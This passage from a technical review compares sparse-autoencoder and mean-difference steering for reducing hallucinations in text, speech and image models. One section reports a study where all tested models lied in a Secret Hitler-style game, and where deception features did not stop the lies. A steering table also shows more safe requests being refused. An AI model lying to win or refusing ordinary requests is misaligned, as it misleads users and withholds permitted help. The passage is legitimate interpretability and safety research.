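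Zhao and colleagues report a bigger improvement because they compare the plain mean difference with the best of the four values of $k$ for each behaviour. Choosing $k$ after seeing the results raises the filtered average from 21.8 to 25.7, which accounts for about two thirds of the apparent gain. Chance alone can produce an increase of this size. If a method's true success rate is 16%, its measured rate on 50 prompts will typically be off by about 5 points, and the best of four equally good and independent versions would look about 5 points better than it really is. Versions tested on the same prompts tend to make the same errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

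SAE-RSV gives more room for this kind of selection, since Wang, Wu and colleagues tuned three coefficients and a feature count for each behaviour, while CAA has only one coefficient to tune. On corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, they show results for 25 combinations of two of the coefficients. Their main comparison uses the highest of the 25 scores, 98%, which is 12 points above CAA's 86%. The average of the 25 is 90.4%, about 4 points above CAA.

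SAE-SSV's ablation shows the effect of supervision most clearly, but He and colleagues ran it only on sentiment. The table shows success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 12.3% without steering.

| | Averages only | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Dense vector | 45.6 (CAA) | not tested |
| SAE features | 13.7 | 63.2 |

Before training, the SAE vector barely worked and did far worse than the dense mean difference. Some of that gap is probably due to steering strength, because the researchers scaled the untrained vector to length 1, while one feature in the trained vector has a weight of 6.76. But training clearly matters a great deal. When they left the language term out of the loss, success fell to 28.6% and 43.3% of outputs were incoherent. This is what one would expect if the remaining terms mostly lengthen the vector.

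The most important comparison, between SAE-SSV and a dense vector trained with the same loss, is missing. ReFT-r1's results in AxBench showed that training on labels can greatly improve dense vectors too. A dense vector trained this way might therefore match or beat SAE-SSV on truthfulness, where SAE-SSV led ITI by only 2.9 points on Llama.

The metric can also favour one method over another that is equally truthful. SRE's main score counts informativeness as half of "truthfulness", and SAE-SSV and SAE-RSV get credit for false statements. A better measure would count the false answers that became true and the true answers that became false, with refusals reported separately. Basu and colleagues nearly do this by counting corrected and lost cases, but they would also have to include the harmless cases.

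## Comparisons in speech recognition and image description

Judging whether a text answer is false takes knowledge of the world, and several of the text comparisons depended heavily on the grader. Speech recognition and image description avoid most of this problem. If a recording contains only traffic noise, any words in the transcript are false. A list of the objects in a photograph is enough to show that a caption mentions a bicycle that isn't there. Contrasting examples are also easy to make. *Revis* (2026) pairs each image with a correct description and a version to which GPT-3.5 has added objects that aren't in the image.

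### Transcripts of recordings without speech

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, often produces fluent sentences from recordings that contain no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* compares SAE and mean-difference steering as remedies in a small and a large version of the model. Both methods act on the encoder, which processes the audio before the model generates text.

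Whisper has a built-in filter that discards a transcript if the model gives "no speech" a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the transcript's tokens is below −1. The study counts a non-speech recording as a hallucination whenever its transcript gets past this filter. The researchers didn't grade the transcripts themselves, and the full test set includes some clips tagged with human sounds, so the measure is less clean than the task allows. A badly damaged model can also score well on it. Steering the small model's first layer with SAE features cut the hallucination rate from 73% to 0.9%, but raised the word error rate on English speech above 100%. (This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, so it has no upper limit.)

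To choose features, the researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on 61,896 non-speech recordings to predict whether Whisper would hallucinate from a recording's average feature activations. They ranked the features by the size of their weights in the classifier and kept the top $k$. About 50 to 100 features were enough to nearly match the classifier's full accuracy, and the final steering used 25 of 6,144 features in the small model and 10 of 10,240 in the large one.

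For each selected feature $j$, let $s_j$ be −1 if the feature predicts hallucination and +1 if it predicts the absence of one. For all other features, $s_j$ is 0. The study tried an additive and a multiplicative edit:

$$z'_j=z_j+\alpha s_j\bar z_j\qquad\text{or}\qquad z'_j=z_j\,\alpha^{s_j}$$

Here $\bar z_j$ is the feature's average activation on a reference set. With $\alpha=1.5$, the multiplicative edit reduces a harmful feature to two thirds of its level and raises a helpful one by half, but it can't activate a feature that is at zero. The additive edit can, and it reduced hallucinations more when $k$ was small, so the researchers used it in the main comparison.

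They then decoded the edited features and put the result in place of Whisper's activation, without adding back the reconstruction error. In the notation used earlier, this gives

$$h'=h-e+\alpha\sum_j s_j\bar z_j\,d_j$$

The last term is a constant vector, as in mean-difference steering, so the two methods differ only in that vector's direction and length and in whether they drop $e$.

The table gives hallucination rates on 26,963 test recordings and error rates on real speech, all in percent. The English columns show word error rates on the clean and harder parts of LibriSpeech, a set of recorded audiobooks. The Chinese columns show character error rates on the FLEURS and AISHELL-1 datasets.

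| Model and method | Hallucination | English, clean | English, harder | Chinese, FLEURS | Chinese, AISHELL-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unsteered | 72.6 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.0 |
| Mean difference, layer 12 | 65.6 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| Mean difference, layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.6 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 62.4 | 39.7 |
| SAE, layer 11 | 38.1 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 33.6 | 35.7 |
| SAE, layer 12 | 14.1 | 4.5 | 11.3 | 79.0 | 93.0 |
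| Large, unsteered | 86.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| Mean difference, layer 32 | 82.4 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| SAE, layer 32 | 29.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

SAE steering reduced hallucinations far more than mean-difference steering. On the small model, the gap at layer 12 is partly due to stronger steering, since the SAE also degraded performance more there. A better comparison is between SAE steering at layer 11 and mean-difference steering at three layers, which reduced hallucinations by similar amounts. SAE steering had lower error rates on all four speech sets. On the large model, it produced fewer hallucinations and fewer English errors than mean-difference steering. This is stronger evidence for SAE steering than any of the text comparisons.

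In Chinese, SAE steering at the last layer made the small model almost useless and raised the large model's error rate on FLEURS from 9% to 43%. The researchers suspect that the dictionary's training data contained no Chinese speech. Even without steering, passing activations through the dictionary raised the small model's error rate on FLEURS from 22% to 30%, on average over the layers. Adding back the reconstruction error would remove this increase, but the study didn't test that.

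Training Whisper's weights still works better than SAE steering. On a set of city sounds, SAE steering at the large model's last layer lowered the hallucination rate from 96.0% to 30.7%. Calm-Whisper, a version with a few retrained attention heads, had a rate of 15.5% and made slightly fewer errors on English speech.

### An earlier test on Whisper

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained the dictionaries that the larger study later used, and the two teams overlap, so their results aren't independent. *AudioSAE* counted a false positive when Whisper gave "no speech" a probability below 0.5 for a non-speech recording. Steering 100 features of the small model lowered the average false positive rate on three datasets from 0.37 to 0.11 and raised the word error rate on clean English from 5.1% to 5.5%. Steering with the mean difference lowered the false positive rate to 0.22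 and raised the word error rate to 5.3%.

This comparison is closer than it looks. The mean difference's false positive rate was still falling at the highest strength Aparin and colleagues tried, so stronger steering might have narrowed the gap. Steering only ten SAE features gave a false positive rate of 0.19 and a word error rate of 5.4%, not far from the mean-difference result. Running the activations through the SAE without steering lowered the false positive rate to 0.30, about a quarter of the total reduction. Tripling the coefficient for the 100 features almost eliminated false positives but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

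### Objects that aren't in the picture

Vision-language models take an image and text as input and produce text. In *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, Hua, He and colleagues (2025) looked for features that were active more often on hallucinated object words in captions than on correct ones, and for features with the opposite pattern. They kept one of each kind. While the model ran, they added the "faithful" feature's direction to the activations of the image and subtracted the "hallucination" feature's direction from those of the generated text. The table shows the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one object that was not in the image, averaged over five runs of 500 images.

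| Model | Ordinary decoding | Best other method | SAE steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 29.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.4 | 44.0 | 41.1 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 45.4 | 45.9 | 38.5 |

The study compares SAE steering only with methods that change how the model selects words, so it doesn't include a mean-difference comparison. The gains from SAE steering were also mostly limited to captions. On yes/no questions about objects, the F1 score changed by at most 0.6 points. When GPT-4o graded answers to more varied questions, steering lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy score from 5.3 to 4.7 out of 10 and made LLaVA-NeXT's answers less detailed.

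The dictionary came from LLaVA-NeXT, but Hua and colleagues also used its directions in the other two models. This is surprising because there is no reason to expect separately trained language models to use the same coordinates for the same property. The steering was also strong, at 80% of the activation's length in LLaVA-1.5. Reversing the directions increased hallucinations in all three models, which suggests that the direction matters. But strong steering in a random direction could also increase them, and the researchers chose the layer and strength for each model, so random directions would have been a useful control.

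In *SAVE*, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.6 10,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture, and chose the feature that was most often active on correct answers relative to wrong ones. Steering with it lowered the share of captions that mentioned absent objects from 31.2% to 21.4%, while steering with random features as a control left it at 31.0% on average. They also tested two dense steering methods, VTI and VISTA. The table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned absent objects and the percentage of hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench, a set of open questions about images.

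| Method | LLaVA-1.6, captions | LLaVA-1.6, answers | LLaVA-NeXT, captions | LLaVA-NeXT, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.2 | 41 | 34.2 | 45 |
| VTI | 29.4 | 47 | 32.8 | 57 |
| VISTA | 26.8 | 41 | 33.4 | 42 |
| SAVE | 21.4 | 36 | 28.0 | 29 |

SAVE beat both dense methods on all four measures. But neither dense method is a plain mean difference computed from the same 10,000 questions that SAVE used, so SAVE's advantage could come from its examples as well as from the dictionary.

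Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, ran a better-controlled comparison on a related goal, getting LLaVA-1.6 to decline questions that it can't answer from the image. They tuned dense steering and SAE steering under the same protocol. On the UNK-VQA benchmark, the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions was 35.2% without steering, 38.2% with dense steering and 38.7% with SAE steering. On the three parts of another benchmark, MM-UPD, SAE steering scored 2.8 to 5.5 points higher than dense steering. Instructing the model to decline unanswerable questions beat both methods on two of those parts. But on UNK-VQA, the same instruction made the model refuse so often that its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 6.1%.

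### Radiology reports

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) steered three models that write reports on chest X-rays. Unlike most of the other teams, they chose features by their effect on the output. They ablated about 500 candidates per layer, one at a time, and counted errors in the resulting reports. At inference, they set to zero the features whose ablation had reduced errors and doubled those whose ablation had increased them. They added only the resulting change to the original activation, which preserves the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. When they replaced the original activation with the decoded one, the reports got sharply worse at all but low strengths.

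With steering, the main metric, GREEN, rose from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3% to 24.9% for CheXOne. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used only the unsteered model as a baseline in these comparisons and left dense steering to future work.

RadVLM's GREEN score improved because steering reduced missed findings, not hallucinations. Steering removed 654 missed findings but added 1,112 false ones, an increase of 21%, and the total number of significant errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014. The score could still rise because GREEN divides the number of correct findings by the sum of correct findings and errors. For example, a report with 4 correct findings and 4 errors, one of them a missed finding, scores 50%. If steering recovers the missed finding but adds a false one, the report has 5 correct findings and 4 errors, and scores 56%. At a score of $G$, each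 recovered finding can offset up to $1/G$ new false ones, which is more than three at RadVLM's baseline of about 28%. On a second set of X-rays, total errors fell by 713, but the gain again came from fewer missed findings.

The researchers also tested whether the three models use similar features. They couldn't match features by number because each model has its own dictionary, so they compared which types of error the top 100 features affected. These error profiles overlapped by 65% to 75% between models for features that improved reports, and by 41% to 58% for those linked to hallucination. The researchers conclude that the quality-promoting features may transfer between models, while the hallucination-linked ones need to be found separately for each. This conclusion fits poorly with Hua and colleagues' success in reusing a hallucination direction, although they combined it with a faithful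 one.

However, nobody moved a feature from one radiology model to another, and the similar profiles may have a simpler cause. At layer 24 of RadVLM, ablating a candidate increased false findings in 494 of 500 cases. If most disturbances have this effect in every model, the quality-promoting features will look alike even if they represent different things.

### Why dictionaries may do better here

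Whisper's failure, producing text for recordings that contain no speech, is unusually narrow. The model only has to detect that there is no speech, and the correct output is then always empty. The same change to the model's activations can therefore work for every such recording, and a few features can provide it.

A narrow failure should also suit a mean difference, so narrowness can't be the whole explanation. The recordings that trigger hallucinations probably also differ from the rest in the kinds of sound they contain, and a mean difference includes those differences too. When Aparin and colleagues computed the mean difference from WHAM, a set of background noise, steering raised the false positive rate on WHAM from 0.51 to 0.57. SAE features chosen on the same set lowered it to 0.29, compared with 0.36 for the SAE without steering. One would expect this if the dictionary helped separate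 the relevant signal from confounds. But a classifier picked the SAE features, and neither Whisper study steered with a dense probe direction, so the selection method may explain part of the SAE features' advantage.

Hasanov and colleagues' results suggest that the failure also has to be visible in the input for SAE steering to work well. Their features worked best when the question didn't fit the image or the answer options didn't fit the question. They did worse when the question was sensible and only the correct option was missing. In that case, simply raising the probability of the "none of the above" option beat SAE steering by 7 points. In a text-only test with Qwen3.5-2B, the same method helped with flawed maths problems but not with questions that required combining several facts.

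False claims about the world often lack such a sign. Nothing in a question about Greenland's national animal indicates that the model is about to answer "Arctic fox". Each question also needs its own correction, and He et al. found that the signal for truth is spread over many features. In text, the closest match to Whisper's problem is a question about a name the model doesn't recognise, because the name is the warning sign and the right response is always to decline. The success on Whisper is therefore better evidence that SAE features can make a model abstain than that they can make it answer correctly.

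## What happens when truth, deception or uncertainty features are changed

Some features in language models have labels that mention deception or missing information, or are more active when the model gives a wrong answer, suggesting that changing them might control false statements. Researchers have turned such features up and down and examined the answers, but mostly without comparing the results to mean-difference steering. Their experiments therefore address the simpler question of whether features linked to false answers also cause them.

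### Deception features on TruthfulQA

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) ran one such test in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, a paper on a different subject. They steered Llama 3.3 70B with a feature dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire. They chose features whose labels concerned deception, such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty", or roleplay. In each trial they randomly picked two to four of these features and either suppressed them all, to between −0.6 and −0.4 on Goodfire's scale, or amplified them all, to between 0.4 and 0.6.

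On TruthfulQA, the model scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Suppression gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 question categories that the researchers could compare, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

But Berg and colleagues don't report a score for the unsteered model, and the meaning of the result depends on it. If the unsteered model scores 0.30, suppressing the features makes it more truthful. If it scores 0.44, suppression has no effect and only amplification makes it less truthful. If it scores 0.65, both interventions make it less truthful, amplification more so.

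The last case is quite possible. In the SAE-SSV experiments, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 32.4% of the TruthfulQA questions. The model here is almost nine times as large, yet 56% of its answers were graded untruthful even with its deception features suppressed. The studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but a truthfulness score of 0.44 looks low for a model of this size.

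The grading adds some doubt. A language model judge labelled each answer "truthful" or "deceptive" without seeing a reference answer, and it had no third option for incoherent or off-topic answers. Amplifying a deception feature may make the steered model write about deception, and amplifying a roleplay feature may make it answer in character. The judge could well have labelled either deceptive. The researchers also didn't steer with random features on this benchmark, so part of the drop to 0.20 may be general damage from strong steering.

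### The same features in a lying game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, also steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's features, but their steering had no visible effect on lying. They used a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which one team tries to deceive the other and has a secret leader. The prompt gives the model the leader's role and an invented history of play, and the other players then ask which team it belongs to. Lying is against the rules, but nobody enforces this, and a truthful answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

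For the steering test, they renamed the teams Snails and Slugs. They found more than 100 features with deception-related labels in the dictionary and tried turning them down as far as −1 or up to +1. Llama, playing the Slugmaster, kept saying "I am a Snail". One feature was labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", a label that also appears among Berg and colleagues' features. The steering tool seems to have worked, because turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

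DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't report how many times they tried each feature. Still, it seems odd that features that more than double a truthfulness score didn't prevent any plain lies.

Part of the explanation may be that the two tests measure different things. Many TruthfulQA questions invite a popular misconception, and the model gains nothing by repeating it. In the game, the prompt states which team the model is on and gives it a reason to lie about that. A feature could affect how likely the model is to repeat misconceptions without affecting whether it lies to win.

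The game is also a much less sensitive test than TruthfulQA. Going from 20% to 44% truthful multiplies the odds of a truthful answer by about 3.1. If Llama would admit its role in 1% of games without steering, the same multiplier would raise that to only about 3%, and a few trials per feature would almost certainly miss the change. The effect of suppression alone is probably even smaller, because the factor of 3.1 compares suppression with amplification, not with no steering. If the TruthfulQA gap came mostly from amplification making answers worse, suppression should have little or no effect in the game, and amplification would have no visible effect because the model is already lying.

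So the two results don't contradict each other, but neither gives much reason to expect that suppressing deception features will produce true answers. DeLeeuw and colleagues give further evidence against expecting this. They found that Gemma Scope features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most transcripts in which a model lied. Only one of the features they expected to be active, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

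A feature with such a label probably responds to text that describes deception, as a novel or court report might. An actual lie such as "I am a Snail" contains no words about deception and reads like any other statement. If the feature is inactive during the lie, ablating it has no effect, and pushing it below zero subtracts a direction that wasn't present in the model's activations.

### Known and unknown names

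Ferrando and colleagues chose their features by activation instead of by label. For each feature $f$, they compared how often it was active on the names of entities that Gemma 2 knew and of those it didn't. They did this separately for four types of entity $t$ (players, films, cities and songs) and scored the feature by its worst result:

$$s(f)=\min_t\left[P(f\text{ active}\mid\text{unknown},t)-P(f\text{ active}\mid\text{known},t)\right]$$

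A feature that recognised only obscure footballers would score badly because it would fail on films and songs. The researchers also discarded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. They took the highest-scoring feature as the "unknown entity" feature and found the "known entity" feature by reversing the subtraction.

Raising the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown entities. Unlike the tests of deception features, this test compared the results with both an unsteered baseline and the average of ten random features steered at the same layer and strength. Editing the model's weights so that it could no longer write anything along the feature's direction sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

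When Gemma recalls a fact about an entity, attention heads in later layers attend to the last token of the name and copy information from it. Raising the unknown-entity feature at that token weakened this attention, even for known entities, while raising the known-entity feature strengthened it. So these features are part of the process that produces the answer, because they affect whether the model retrieves anything about the entity.

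Steering with these features at a constant strength is crude, though. Ferrando and colleagues measured refusals on unknown entities, where refusing is right, but the same steering also made the model refuse a question about a famous player. A useful intervention would have to increase refusals more for unknown names than for known ones, and we can't tell whether it does from the refusal rate on unknown names alone.

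Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, also studied models inventing facts about unknown entities. They built a dataset to isolate this behaviour, used sparse projections to extract directions for it, and found that adding those directions could change the model's behaviour with little disruption. This agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' result.

### Beating a random control while getting worse

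Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, roughly as well as a mean difference or a probe. But steering with it had no effect on refusal calibration (refusing when the model doesn't know the answer and responding when it does).

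Vicentino then ablated 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary. This time the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating random sets of 200 features. Vicentino also had Claude check whether the answers were correct. The results for entities the model knew are below, in percent. The last column is the remainder, presumably mostly refusals.

| | Right | Wrong | Neither |
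|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 8 | 62 | 30 |
| After ablation | 0 | 77 | 23 |

The model answered more questions and got all of them wrong. Vicentino concludes that the 200 features had exposed a way of inducing hallucination.

A random control can't detect this problem. It compares some measurement $m$ under the chosen intervention with the same measurement under random ones:

$$z=\frac{m_{\text{chosen}}-\text{mean}(m_{\text{random}})}{\text{standard deviation}(m_{\text{random}})}$$

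A large $z$ means that ablating the chosen features changes $m$ more than ablating random ones does, but the change can be harmful. Suppose $m$ is the share of known-entity questions that the model doesn't answer, and that ablating random sets gives a mean of 30% with a standard deviation of 1 point. If ablating the chosen features lowers $m$ to 23%, the effect is 7 standard deviations. This looks like better calibration because the model declines fewer questions about entities it knows, but $z$ doesn't measure whether the extra answers are right.

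Without steering, the model gets only 8% of the answers right about entities it "knows", which is strange. Either it doesn't know them very well or the grader was very strict. Because so few answers were right to begin with, the fall to zero is a small drop, and the rise in wrong answers is more informative.

The same caution applies to Ferrando and colleagues' random control. It rules out the possibility that strong steering in any direction makes Gemma refuse, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the answers Gemma still gives.

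### Uncertainty features

It should be easier to make a model express doubt than to make it answer correctly, since the words for doubt are much the same for every question. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) supports this. It describes 34 cases in which a model should have expressed uncertainty and didn't. Multiplying the activations of the model's top 20 uncertainty features by 1.5 corrected 23 of them, and multiplying by 2.5 corrected 32. When the researchers suppressed the same features in cases where the model had rightly expressed uncertainty, it stopped doing so altogether.

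The features also worked in a second test, in which the right response was sometimes "I don't know". Tripling their activations turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know" and raised accuracy from 72.7% to 82.7%. This gain would be hard to achieve in practice because the researchers boosted the features only when they already knew the model was wrong.

The percentages imply about 300 cases, of which about 218 were already correct. Boosting the features in those cases could not raise accuracy and might lower it, for example by turning a right answer into "I don't know". If that happened 30 times, the whole gain would disappear. The features change how much doubt the model expresses, but someone still has to decide when that doubt is justified.

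Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate doubt from error. Their test used 14,042 MMLU questions with four options each, half for finding features and half for testing them. They measured a model's uncertainty about a question by the entropy of its four answer probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln p_i$$

This is 0 when the model gives one option all the probability and 1.39 when it gives every option 25%. The researchers called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest entropy uncertain, and left out the rest. They then made two comparisons:

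- Uncertainty features are more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers.
- Error features are more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers.

Features that passed both tests went into a separate, mixed group. The researchers suppressed a feature by ablating it at the final token while keeping the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Suppressing uncertainty features often lowered accuracy. The largest drop from suppressing a single feature was 10.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 8.7 points in Gemma-2-9B. Some of these features, whatever they represent, apparently help the model answer correctly, so suppressing them is a poor way to reduce errors.

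Suppressing the mixed features gave the only improvement in accuracy. Patel and colleagues first suppressed candidate features one at a time and kept those whose suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. They then suppressed all the remaining features together (55 in Llama and 39 in Gemma) on the held-out questions. They screened the random features in the table the same way.

| Suppressed features | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
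|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Llama got about 77 more questions right out of 7,021, and Gemma about 14. Changing the same features also raised Llama's accuracy on two other question sets by 0.7 to 0.8 points.

The change in entropy is much larger. After the intervention, Llama's entropy was typically about 0.2, which is what a model has when it gives one option 96% of the probability and splits the rest evenly. Llama was still wrong on 37% of the questions. The lower entropy is probably a change for the worse for someone worried about confident false statements, though Patel and colleagues count it as an improvement.

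Changing features can also make a model more confident but less accurate. When the researchers selected features only for lowering entropy, entropy fell by nearly the same amount, but accuracy dropped by 10.8 points.

### Features that mark wrong answers

Suppressing the error features changed accuracy very little on average, although they seemed the most promising ones to remove because they are more active when the model is confidently wrong. In Llama, 68% of the 137 that Patel and colleagues tested had almost no effect on accuracy when suppressed, and the average change was −0.03 points. In Gemma, 42% of 195 had no effect, and the average change was −0.01 points.

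Patel and colleagues conclude that these features track errors without contributing to them, but the evidence for the tracking is weak. In Llama, a classifier that used only the error features predicted whether an answer was right little better than chance. The researchers searched about a million features at a 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. When they split confident from uncertain questions at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error features kept that label, although most of the others moved to the mixed group. Some of the error features may have been linked to wrong answers only by chance, and suppressing those should have no effect.

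Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, ran a stricter test on two small Gemma 3 models. They used eight multiple-choice datasets, including TruthfulQA, and looked for features that predicted errors on at least two of them. They rejected any feature whose activation depended strongly on the letter of the right answer, the prompt's format, the order of the options or the topic. They found 81,304 candidates without using the answer key to choose where to look, and 2,205 of these passed. They narrowed these down to 55, partly by checking whether each feature's decoder direction pointed toward right or wrong answer letters.

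They then changed one feature at a time on test questions by setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or raising it by one of three amounts. The table shows how often the model's answer changed. HalluSAE, an earlier method, selects features that predict errors without such a filter.

| Features and position | Interventions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, question or options | 41,280 | 35 | 36 |
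| Random, question or options | 28,545 | 8 | 13 |
| Selected, final token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 |
| Random, final token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 |
| HalluSAE, final token | 3,650 | 5 | 9 |

Changing the selected features at the question and options corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. This is another case where selected features did better than random ones, and the difference is statistically reliable. But changing the selected features also turned 36 right answers wrong, one more than the number of wrong answers it corrected.

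The table pools suppression and amplification, which could hide a consistent effect. If raising a feature always helped and lowering it always hurt, the gains and losses could roughly cancel out. Nourbakhsh and colleagues checked for such a pattern and found that the direction of the effect wasn't stable when they reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

There is a simple reason to expect this. Let $u_y$ be the direction that raises the model's score for the right letter, and $u_w$ the direction that raises its score for the strongest wrong letter. Adding $\alpha$ units of a feature's decoder direction $d_f$ changes the gap between the two scores by roughly

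$$\alpha\,d_f\cdot(u_y-u_w)$$

if one ignores what later layers do with the change. Suppose $d_f$ favours A over B. The push then helps when A is right and hurts by the same amount when B is right, so swapping the two options turns a correction into an error. A feature can only help in both cases if later layers turn the same push into support for different letters, depending on the question.

HalluSAE's features changed the score gap by an average of 1.76, compared with 0.15 for the selected features at the same token, but they still didn't correct significantly more answers. The filter rejected 95.5% of the features that HalluSAE's classifier used, so much of what they had picked up was probably format or topic.

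These experiments tested only models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and changed one feature at a time. Using larger models or changing several features at once might work better, although Vicentino's results with 200 features suggest that a stronger effect can be worse.

### Marking an error without producing it

A feature can be correlated with false statements without causing them. An unfamiliar topic might both activate the feature and lead the model to answer wrongly, in which case suppressing the feature would not supply the missing knowledge. The feature might instead respond to a false statement already in the text, so that it activates too late to have caused the statement. Or it might help keep the model from making things up, activating where errors are likely but often too weakly to prevent them. Suppressing it would then lead to more errors.

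*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) reports examples that fit the last two descriptions. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model is supposed to answer from documents included in the prompt, and a hallucination is a claim that those documents contradict or don't support. The researchers collected human-labeled answers and ranked features by how much information their highest activation in an answer gave about whether the answer contained a hallucination.

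One of the most predictive features in Llama-3.1-8B is active just before numbers and dates that the documents don't support, for example on the word "of" in "at the age of". Suppressing it is the obvious remedy. The table shows how the model continued two sentences when the researchers fixed the feature at different values. The documents contained no such information in either case.

| Feature value | "at the age of ..." | "scheduled to be released in ..." |
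|---|---|---|
| −20 | 30 | 2016 |
| 0 | 25 | the future |
| 20 | an unspecified age | an unspecified time frame |

Suppressing the feature left the model inventing ages, and raising it stopped the invention in both sentences. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the feature reflects an internal recognition that the coming detail may be unsupported. A simpler explanation is that its decoder direction promotes the word "unspecified", which appears in both of the faithful continuations. That would fix these two sentences but might do little for other kinds of error. The researchers present the two sentences as case studies, without error rates or random features for comparison.

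One feature in Llama-2-13B is associated with false claims about opening hours, but it usually becomes active only when the model is already writing the false day or time. The researchers could still change the outcome by raising the feature one token earlier. In one case, the model had claimed that a restaurant was open from 11:00 to 21:00 every day, and with the feature raised it gave the Monday hours listed in the source data. But the researchers already knew where the error would be. A system that waits for the feature to become active would intervene after the false word, and the gap between the error and the activation varies between answers.

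Xiong and colleagues therefore mainly use the features to check finished answers, telling the model which words look unsupported and asking it to revise them. Human annotators found hallucinations in 32 of 45 answers before this feedback and in 25 afterwards.

The example of the invented ages also matters for the steering methods described earlier, because several of them use a correlation to decide whether to raise or lower a feature. The Whisper study lowered features that predicted hallucination, and SRE switched off features that were active only on false prompts. Suppressing a feature is right if it helps produce the error but wrong if it helps prevent it, and the activations on true and false examples can look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires both raising and lowering the feature and checking the answers.

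## Side effects and specificity at equal strength

A direction that reduces false statements may be a bad choice if it also makes the model worse at arithmetic or quicker to refuse. Advocates of sparse autoencoder features expect less of this damage, because a feature should represent something narrower than a mean-difference direction does. But the methods have to be compared at the same gain, since any method looks safe when it barely changes the model.

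Cho and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B toward refusing harmful requests at several multiples of CorrSteer's default strength. The table gives their results in percent.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4 | 2.4 | 52.2 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 9.5 | 52.3 |
| 1 | 60.4 | 21.9 | 52.0 |
| 1.5 | 60.4 | 36.7 | 51.4 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 49.9 |

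Comparing methods at their default settings can mislead, because nothing ensures that the defaults are equally strong. In the rows for 0.5 and 1.5, the same method refuses almost four times as many safe requests at the higher strength, a difference that could be mistaken for one between two methods.

Dividing the damage by the gain still makes weaker settings look better. KL divergence is zero without steering and can't be negative, so for small changes it grows with roughly the square of the change. In the earlier example, moving two equally likely tokens to 60% and 40% gave a divergence of about 0.02. Doubling the shift, to 70% and 30%, raises it to about 0.09, so the damage per point of shift more than doubles. The safest comparison is between settings with equal gains.

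*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a study of models that control robots, tries a wider range of strengths for SAE vectors than for mean differences, because the same coefficient may not have the same effect on both. The scaling rule also affected results in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), where scaling SAE steering to the typical size of the activations gave the best average rating, but a fixed strength often gave more outputs with a very high rating.

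### When two ways of matching disagree

Researchers usually equalise strength by norm or by KL divergence. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same intervention. The main test used subject-verb agreement. After a singular subject, a model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" as the next word. The researchers replaced the levels of a few SAE features with those from a matching plural sentence and checked whether "are" became more likely than "is".

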